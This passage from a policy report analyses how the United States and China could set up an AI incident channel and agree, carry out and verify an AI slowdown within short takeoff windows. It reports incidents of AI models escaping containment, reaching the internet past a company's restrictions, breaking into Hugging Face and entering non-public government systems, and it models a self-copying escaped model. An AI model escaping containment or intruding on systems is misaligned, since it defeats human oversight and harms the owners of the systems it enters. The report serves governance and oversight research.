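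Human judges see a smaller difference. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 on a leaderboard where people compare answers, while the best models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek scored 1,449 and 1,424 (Stanford HAI, 2026). On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, a gap of 54 points means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. But a model can give pleasant answers without being good at AI research, so Epoch's estimate is the better guide here. Neither comparison includes unreleased models.

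China's lag behind the United States, measured while both are advancing, may understate how long China would need to catch up if American development stopped. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. One form of copying is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If China progressed at only half its recent pace without new American models to learn from, a seven-month gap would take 14 months to close. A ban that prevented copying could slow China similarly, even if American developers continued.

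An intelligence explosion in one country would widen the gap much faster. If American progress ran at five times its normal speed for six months while China's did not change, the United States would make 30 months of ordinary progress and China six. A seven-month lead would grow to 31 months. China would then have good reason to demand a halt early, and some American officials would have reason to delay one. Theft of the models could erase the lead in a day. The AI Futures Project does not think Anthropic and OpenAI are yet secure against today's AI agents, although it says they may protect the models themselves better than their other systems.

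### Three illustrative windows

The three windows below are illustrations, not forecasts. They apply the formula *W = L − w − e* to invented values within the range of the estimates above, so that later chapters can compare the windows with the time governments need. In all three, a slowdown comes too late if it takes effect less than three months before superintelligence.

| Illustrative window | Automated coder to superintelligence (*L*) | Delay before a credible warning (*w*) | Safety margin (*e*) |
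|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 12 months | 7.5 months | 3 months |
| Six months | 12 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Eighteen months | 24 months | 3 months | 3 months |

The first two windows differ only in the warning delay. Governments that recognised the same takeoff four and a half months sooner would have four times as long to act. The third window has the same warning delay as the second but a slower takeoff, close to Lifland's median.

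If China reached each milestone seven months after the United States, it would have its own automated coder two weeks before the warning in the six-week window and four months after the warning in the other two. In all three cases it would reach that stage before the window closed, so a slowdown that bound only American companies would leave a second takeoff under way in China.

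## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In the shortest of the three illustrative windows, governments would have six weeks after a warning to put a slowdown into effect, which is too little time if they must first set up a way to communicate. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. By mid-November, they had not said publicly who would answer it or what they would use it to report.

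### Contacts before 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The two leaders made more progress on a narrower question, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It was easy to accept because neither side had to give up anything it was known to want. Neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check compliance.

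Experts had been meeting unofficially for longer. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed AI and national security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together prominent Western and Chinese computer scientists. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies together, partly by reporting incidents. None of these experts could commit a government, but two years before officials proposed a channel, they had described much of what it would need.

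### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. According to a photo caption in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), they agreed to a new round of talks. Both accounts could be right if the leaders agreed to talk without settling on a forum.

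Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. China called the accusation groundless. At about the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A week later he said he was open to discussing shared risks with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

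Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. He told reporters afterwards that the dialogue was now in place and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue, held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

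Placing the dialogue under the trade talks gave it a schedule and two senior officials who already knew each other. It may also make the dialogue easier to interrupt. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China has previously cancelled military talks in protest over unrelated issues.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced the results late on the 25th in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments. They are nearly identical, with these differences:

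- The White House calls the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text has "AI Dialogue".
- The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.
- The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

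The difference in names matters little as long as "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred term for AI, but someone could later argue that an "SI incident" must involve an unusually powerful system.

The governments agreed on the channel five days after the United States proposed it, compared with 190 days for the Washington–Moscow hotline. But the hotline memorandum settled the technical details and the costs, while the 2026 agreement is one sentence long.

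### What happened in November

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary did not list either subject. Bessent also expected the two sides to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The speech came 46 days after the summit, and he still described the channel as something to be established. Installing the 1963 hotline took 71 days, so the delay was not yet unusual.

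Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also less well supported, because the reports rest on Bessent's account, whereas both governments published the 2024 statement. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

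It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. The governments had announced no separate date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the dialogue, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue, or they may have met privately. China was more open about trade, and its commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had first met by video on 13 November, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

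### What a working channel needs

The table compares six requirements with what the governments had made public by mid-November. They may have settled more in private.

| Requirement | Public by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition of a reportable incident | Only general phrases, such as "serious incidents" |
| Named staff on both sides | Not public |
| Response time | Alerts should be "prompt"; no deadline, and no stated duty to reply |
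| Authentication | Not in either summit text |
| Protection of secrets | Not in either summit text |
| Rehearsals | Not in either summit text |

The definition of an incident is the hardest of these to agree on. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how the choice of wording could affect which incidents are reported. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service, though the company found no evidence that it had opened any individual's records. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both were arguably serious incidents involving American models, but it is doubtful that either threatened China's national security, so Washington could have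 stayed silent about them under the September wording.

The two governments could copy the test for notifying the World Health Organization of an outbreak, which requires notification when at least two of four criteria are met. For AI, the four criteria could be that the model acted without instructions, it reached computers outside its developer's control, it crossed a border, and its developer can no longer shut it down.

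The remaining requirements are easier to meet because the governments can borrow solutions from older hotlines, such as constant test messages and exchanged encryption keys. Lim and Kok quote Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua institute, who wants designated contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures. He thinks these would help the two countries establish facts and intentions early in a crisis without needing to trust each other first.

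A second line could complicate coordination. According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI system broke into a military network, officials would have to know which line to use, and whoever answered would have to tell the others.

### An escaped model, step by step

Suppose a model at an American company copies itself onto rented servers in several countries, including China, and the number of copies doubles every day. The times below, which are invented, compare a channel with nothing arranged in advance with one whose rules, staff and standard messages are ready.

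| Step | Nothing settled | Settled in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices and confirms the escape | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| The company tells the US government | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Officials decide to alert China | 48 hours | 2 hours |
| Officials write the message and remove secrets | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| The right Chinese official receives and authenticates it | 12 hours | 1 hour |
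| Chinese officials decide what to do and reach the server companies | 48 hours | 12 hours |
| Total | 168 hours | 41 hours |

Without preparation, the alert and the response take a week, which is a sixth of the shortest illustrative window. By the time the response is complete, there are 128 copies for every original, compared with about three with preparation. Sending the message takes almost no time in either case.

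The first avoidable delay occurs inside the United States, where a company might spend a day with its lawyers before telling anyone. A line between governments would not shorten that delay. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, identifies the absence of the private sector as a gap in the proposal.

American officials would then have a good reason to hesitate. To get help, they would have to tell China where the copies were running, and Chinese authorities could keep one, giving a rival one of the most advanced American systems. The officials might therefore try to shut the copies down quietly first, which would use up the hours when Chinese help would be most useful.

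Staying silent is also dangerous, because Chinese analysts might find an American program spreading through Chinese networks and take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a technical event could be misread in this way because the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no shared understanding of how to respond.

The Chinese recipients of an alert would still have to decide whether to believe it, since an attacker could also call an attack an accident. They would probably want technical evidence, such as a way to recognise the model's traffic, and American officials would have to approve sharing that evidence. The two governments could prepare by agreeing on a standard message, as Washington and Moscow did for a missile that had gone off course. It could state that a model had escaped, list the affected addresses and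 ask the recipient to isolate them.

### Whether the channel is worth having

Supporters value regular contact more than the line itself. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups that the two countries agreed to in September could help keep disputes from escalating. The record of older hotlines supports this view, because American calls to China went unanswered when officials had no routine of taking them.

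Former American officials told Chow that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, and it gives them reason to fear what the talks would reveal. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that isn't sensitive. That would be safer, but an alert about a real escape may be useless without the sensitive details.

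The channel could also mislead, as Johnson's incomplete hotline message about the USS Liberty could have in 1967. A government could conceal a cyberattack behind a false incident report, or report small incidents honestly to make its silence about a large one more convincing. False comfort may be the more likely problem, since leaders who believe they have a working line may put off staffing and testing it. Harjani doubts that the two sides will use the channel effectively.

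The two presidents want different things from the arrangement. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His administration also opposes global rules. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A channel between the two governments is compatible with that position because it creates no new rules or institution.

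Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). China has also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to a headline in The Express Tribune (2026). But Beijing objects to measures that could keep it from catching up with the United States, even if it supports coordination on safety.

### Why notification is not a slowdown

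The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). An alert describes something that has already happened, and each country can decide case by case whether to send one. Sending it causes the sender some embarrassment and may reveal secrets. A slowdown would restrict what both countries do for months or longer, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Harjani expects the channel to change little about the competition.

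A working channel would shorten the time to first contact and could help the two governments reach a shared diagnosis. They would still have to make a proposal, bargain over it, carry it out and verify it.

The channel might not carry news of an intelligence explosion. A developer would want to stop an escaped model, but a model that speeds up AI research may be doing what its developer hoped. A government whose companies were pulling ahead would have no accident to report and a strong reason to keep quiet. The two sides could add a threshold to their definition of an incident, such as AI research at any company doubling in speed within three months. But reporting that a company had crossed the threshold would show a rival how far ahead it was, so this would require much more trust than reporting an accident.

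## Could rival states agree and carry out an AI slowdown in time

A slowdown would require much more of the United States and China than an incident alert. Each government would have to agree with the other on what work to stop, stop it at its own companies, and prove that it had stopped. A company can halt its models in under a minute, but some of the tools for proving that work has stopped would take years to develop.

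The timetables that researchers have proposed start when both leaders want a deal, which had not happened by September 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Trump agreed with Xi to share information on AI dangers but said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Stopping the work

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in a training run got past the company's restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. By Condon's account, OpenAI decided on this wider pause about five days after the incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the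 whole pause, the company's second in three months, from 20 September to 1 October.

Carrying out such a decision now takes little time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision. The output also stops if the system itself fails. This safeguard matters because the company's kill switch failed in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

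OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop its most advanced work for eleven days, but the company needed nobody's consent and decided alone when its new safeguards were good enough to resume. A national halt would have to cover competitors who fear losing ground to one another, and a foreign government would want evidence that they had all complied.

### A first deal within weeks

A 2026 proposal is modeled on the Cuban missile crisis rather than on treaty diplomacy. Once the American government had decided to act, officials would spend two to four weeks in a "scramble" to reach a first deal with China. This interim deal would give the two governments about three months to prepare a durable agreement that other states could join.

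Under the interim deal, companies could keep developing AI but would have to stop before their systems began improving themselves without restraint. The American companies would sign a voluntary charter and check one another's compliance. Probably only a few data centres could support such self-improvement, so the two governments would focus their monitoring on those. They would rely on satellites, intelligence services and human inspectors, since officials in a crisis would not trust technical tools they had never used. Meanwhile, a crash programme would develop better tools. Fewer than 100 people now work full-time on verifying AI agreements, and the proposal assumes that a first deal would increase that number at least a hundredfold.

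The estimate of two to four weeks is a guess. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev reached terms faster, within six days of first contact, but American pilots had already photographed the missiles, so the negotiators knew what had to be removed. In an AI crisis, officials without an agreed list of data centres would have to draw one up first. The estimate also leaves out the time a government needs to decide what to do, which took Kennedy more than six days.

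### Auditors inside the companies

Inspectors could learn much more inside an AI company than from satellite images. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese auditors work in each other's leading AI companies. The auditors would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and could question staff and inspect hardware. Most AI companies already log their experiments and record employees' screens and keystrokes, so the main technical task would be to give the auditors access. AI systems could search the logs for suspicious activity.

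Auditors with this access could enforce precise rules. They could examine the jobs using the most computing power, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and stop those agents from launching training runs. Choussat and Khoja argue that none of this needs new technology, but they give no timetable. The governments would still have to agree on what auditors may see and recruit auditors who understand AI research.

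Auditors from a rival state could learn an AI company's secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these companies already leak, because employees change jobs and foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. But those inspections risked less, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, whereas an auditor who reads an AI company's code and logs can learn how its models are built. The risk would also be greater for the United States, because China is behind in AI and its auditors would learn more in California than American auditors would in Shenzhen.

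### A registry of chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly fewer than developers used for models near the frontier in mid-2025. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

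To enforce these limits, MIRI's draft would bring almost all AI chips under supervision. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find, register and move its clusters. Finding the large data centres might take only days or weeks, and intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. Gathering the smaller clusters would take longer because the declared sites might need more capacity.

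Verification that reveals fewer secrets takes longer to set up. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the data centres. Engineers would probably need less than two years to design and test a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, and could then fit it to existing chips. MIRI's draft cites an estimate of two to five years for built-in chip controls that could resist covert tampering by a state, although weaker versions might be ready in months. Governments in a hurry would therefore have to accept intrusive inspections.

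A limit on training would not be enough once a takeoff had begun. By then AI systems would be doing much of the research, and they could continue without any large training run. MIRI's draft acknowledges that once developers have trained such systems, governments must also control their use. At that stage, auditors who can see what a company's AI agents are doing would help more than inspectors who count chips.

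### A treaty that waits for a trigger

Governments could also negotiate before the crisis. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposes a treaty that would limit AI development only when models come close to threatening the whole world. A global network of AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge when that point had come. Governments would control access to computing power to make developers cooperate.

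Such a treaty resembles the coded hotline messages that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1976. Once a crisis began, the parties would only have to confirm that a model had passed the threshold. But they would need to agree beforehand on the tests and who runs them, and China does not belong to the existing network of institutes. If the trigger were vague, the parties would have to argue about it during the crisis, when the country whose companies were ahead would have the most reason to dispute the result.

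Some people in the industry support this preparatory work. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI research, according to Choussat and Khoja. OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

### How long arms control took

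Arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow give a better idea of how much time verification adds. In the table, "time to agree" runs from the start of substantive talks.

| Agreement | Time to agree | From agreement to effect | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing moratorium, 1958 | No joint text | 70 days after the American offer | Each side's own instruments |
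| Limited test ban, 1963 | 10 days | 77 days | Each side's own instruments |
| SALT I limits on missiles, 1972 | About 2½ years | About 4 months | Satellites |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 3 years | 20 months | International inspectors |
| START I cuts in nuclear weapons, 1991 | About 9 years | More than 3 years | Satellites and on-site inspections |

The nuclear test moratorium was the simplest case. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open. Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. The three governments had no treaty and no inspectors, yet none of them tested again for almost three years.

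Khrushchev then ended the moratorium with almost no warning. Soviet scientists exploded a device on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric ones. Its instruments detected the first Soviet explosion promptly, but its intelligence services had missed the preparations.

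The test ban of 1963 looks like the best precedent for a rapid agreement, but it followed five years of negotiations between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union over a complete ban. Those talks had stalled over how many inspections a year were needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow would accept no more than three. When the three states opened new talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963, they avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out. Their negotiators initialled a treaty ten days later, and it took effect on 10 October.

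AI training, like an underground nuclear test, is harder to identify from a distance than an atmospheric test. A satellite can photograph a large data centre and measure its heat, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model. An AI agreement that relied only on outside observation would therefore leave out much of the training that a slowdown needs to limit.

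The agreements with on-site inspections took much longer than the two test restrictions. Some of the difference had other causes, since START I also required deep cuts and the Soviet Union collapsed before the treaty took effect. Still, the record gives little reason to expect rivals to negotiate new inspection rules in a few weeks. If they needed a deal that quickly, they would probably have to start with the monitoring methods they already had.

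### What a cheater could gain

Suppose the United States leads China by seven months when both stop. China secretly resumes work at half its normal speed, and the Americans take four months to notice. China gains two months of progress, so the American lead falls to five months. More generally, the cheater gains

*s × (D + ℓ)*

where *s* is the speed of the secret work as a share of normal speed, and *D* and *ℓ* are the detection lag and restart time in Gan's condition. The leader stays ahead as long as this gain is smaller than its lead. The table assumes that it can restart at once.

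| American lead at the start | Speed of secret Chinese work | Detection lag | China's gain | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Half | 4 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | Half | 12 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | Normal | 4 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | Normal | 4 months | 4 months | China leads by 1 month |
| 7 months | Five times normal | 4 months | 20 months | China leads by 13 months |

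If a secret project did research at ordinary speed, the United States could tolerate slow detection. But if AI systems made the project's research five times as fast, the United States would have to discover it and restart within six weeks. Inspections that would be good enough today could therefore be much too slow during a takeoff.

The American lead protects only the United States against cheating. If the United States secretly continued AI development at half its normal speed for four months, its lead would grow from seven months to nine, and at five times normal speed it would grow to 27. China has no lead to protect it, so it would have good reason to demand faster and more intrusive inspections than it offered. The United States, whose laboratories are more advanced, would be reluctant to open them.

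Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's example, joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Suppose a violation that is discovered in time leads to an open race, and the probability of this is *q*. Cheating then pays less than restraint if

*1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q) < 2.5*

which holds when *q* is above about 32%. The payoffs are illustrative, and a government that expected permanent military dominance would value a successful violation far more. If secret success were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the probability of discovery would have to exceed 83%.

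A short restart time also discourages cheating. After the Soviet tests of 1961, American military leaders supported the 1963 treaty only on the condition that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric testing. An AI company could similarly keep its research staff together and its chips in working order during a pause. But a rival might mistake those preparations for a plan to break the agreement. Inspectors would need to distinguish a laboratory ready to restart from one that had already restarted.

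### Terms for leaving

A government may sign more quickly if it knows how it can leave an agreement. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

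Finke would put the limits into effect first and negotiate the conditions for lifting them later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer left even more for later, since it committed its members to research but set no binding limits on emissions. Finke's plan would save time because governments would not first have to settle their disagreements about which dangers matter most and what would count as solving them. But it would leave a hard negotiation for the final years, when companies could be preparing to race as soon as the limits ended.

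Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips for a frontier training run, members would have time to respond while it was still building the data centre. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them inoperable. These terms would make withdrawal safer for everyone else, but a government unsure about the treaty would be less willing to join.

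Neither clause suits an interim deal that lasts only three months, because the deal would expire before the notice period ended. A fixed end date, with renewal if both sides agree, would be simpler. Notice periods also constrain only governments that leave openly, and a government that intended to cheat would stay in the agreement.

### Six weeks, six months and eighteen months

The table compares the proposals with the three illustrative windows. It assumes that none of the work in the second column begins before the warning, except what the third column lists.

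| Measure | Time to set up | Needed beforehand | Shortest window it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim deal, checked by satellites, intelligence and visits | 2–4 weeks to agree, then days or weeks to cover large sites | List of sites and terms for visits | Six weeks, barely |
| Auditors inside companies | No published estimate | Trained auditors and rules on access | Probably six months |
| Registry and consolidation of chips | 120 days after entry into force | Treaty text and chip sales records | Six months, if in force within two |
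| Monitoring processors added to chips | Up to two years | A working design | None |
| Secure controls built into chips | 2–5 years | Years of research | None |
| Conditional treaty | Time to confirm the trigger | The treaty, its tests and its inspections | Six weeks |

A president who took as long as Kennedy to contact the other side would use up about six days of the six-week window. A four-week scramble after that would leave about eight days to halt the work and check the halt, while a two-week scramble would leave about 22. The companies could stop in time in either case, but inspectors could reach only a few sites unless the governments had agreed in advance on the list of sites and the terms of access.

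A deal that took effect just in time would still have to slow AI progress enough to leave time for the next negotiation. If eight days of normal progress remained and the deal cut the pace to a tenth, the window would last another 80 days, which is less than the three months the interim deal is supposed to provide. In the shortest window, the deal would therefore have to stop progress almost completely. A mild limit on new training runs would postpone the deadline by only a few days.

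Six months would allow a less drastic interim deal. A three-month deal that took effect after seven weeks and halved the pace of progress would use up only a month and a half of the window, leaving about three months to negotiate a durable agreement. A full registry of chips would also be possible, but a week of deliberation, four weeks of talks and 120 days of registration would leave less than a month to spare. If registration had to wait another 77 days for the treaty to enter into force, as long as the 1963 test ban took, the registry would be finished after about 232 days, roughly seven weeks too late. The governments could avoid this delay by applying the treaty provisionally while legislatures considered it.

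With eighteen months, the governments could follow that slower schedule, complete the registry and still have about ten months left. They could also train auditors properly and negotiate stricter rules on access. The pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still be too slow, because that treaty took 20 months to enter into force after it opened for signature. Monitoring processors would probably not be ready in time either, unless engineers had started on them at least six months before the warning.

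### Objections to a fast agreement

A government might hide a whole project from inspectors. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips each country declares, then using satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because developers can spread a training run across several small sites. MIRI's draft adds surprise inspections and asylum for whistleblowers.

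The gaps could still be large in the first weeks. MIRI's draft suggests that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. By its figures, 16 of these chips would need about two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, so 10,000 working together just as efficiently could finish one in little more than a day. A run a hundred times larger would take them about four months. A small hidden site could therefore break the training limit before anyone noticed, but that alone would not put its owner ahead. A secret project moving at a tenth of normal speed would make only 12 days' worth of normal progress in four months. A three-month deal could survive a few such projects, but a permanent one would need a much more complete count of chips.

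Better algorithms could also defeat the limits, because developers need less computing power each year to reach the same level of capability. MIRI's draft puts the reduction at about threefold a year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of about 10²² operations could match what now takes 10²⁴. The draft would therefore also ban some AI research, with interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. Such a ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, because researchers can develop ideas anywhere.

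Over three months, the same trend would cut the computing power needed by about a quarter. But if AI systems made algorithmic research five times as fast, the cut would be about three quarters. Those systems need many chips to run, so inspectors who limited their use would also slow algorithmic research. This is another reason for the first deal to cover more than training.

Negotiators with two weeks might define a forbidden activity so loosely that each government reads it differently, or so narrowly that companies can work around it. Supporters of an interim deal accept this risk because they expect to replace the terms within months. The 1963 test ban treaty shows that replacing them could take far longer. Its signatories promised to keep seeking a ban on all nuclear tests, but they continued testing underground for decades, and a complete ban has still not entered into force. An expiry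 date would pressure governments to improve a weak deal, but they might let it lapse instead.

The United States and China could agree to a pause first and bring in other states afterwards. MIRI's draft estimates that if both paused, anyone else would probably need a couple of years to catch up. It proposes persuading other states with trade benefits, export controls and sanctions, and would allow sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The threat of force might deter a determined government, but a strike based on a mistaken report could start a war.

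Even a deal between only the United States and China would need Taiwan's help from the start. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and inspectors would want those factories' records to check both countries' declarations. Kennedy and Khrushchev saved time by settling their terms without Cuba and Turkey, but then spent months dealing with both. American and Chinese leaders could lose time the same way if they waited until after signing to ask Taiwan for its records.
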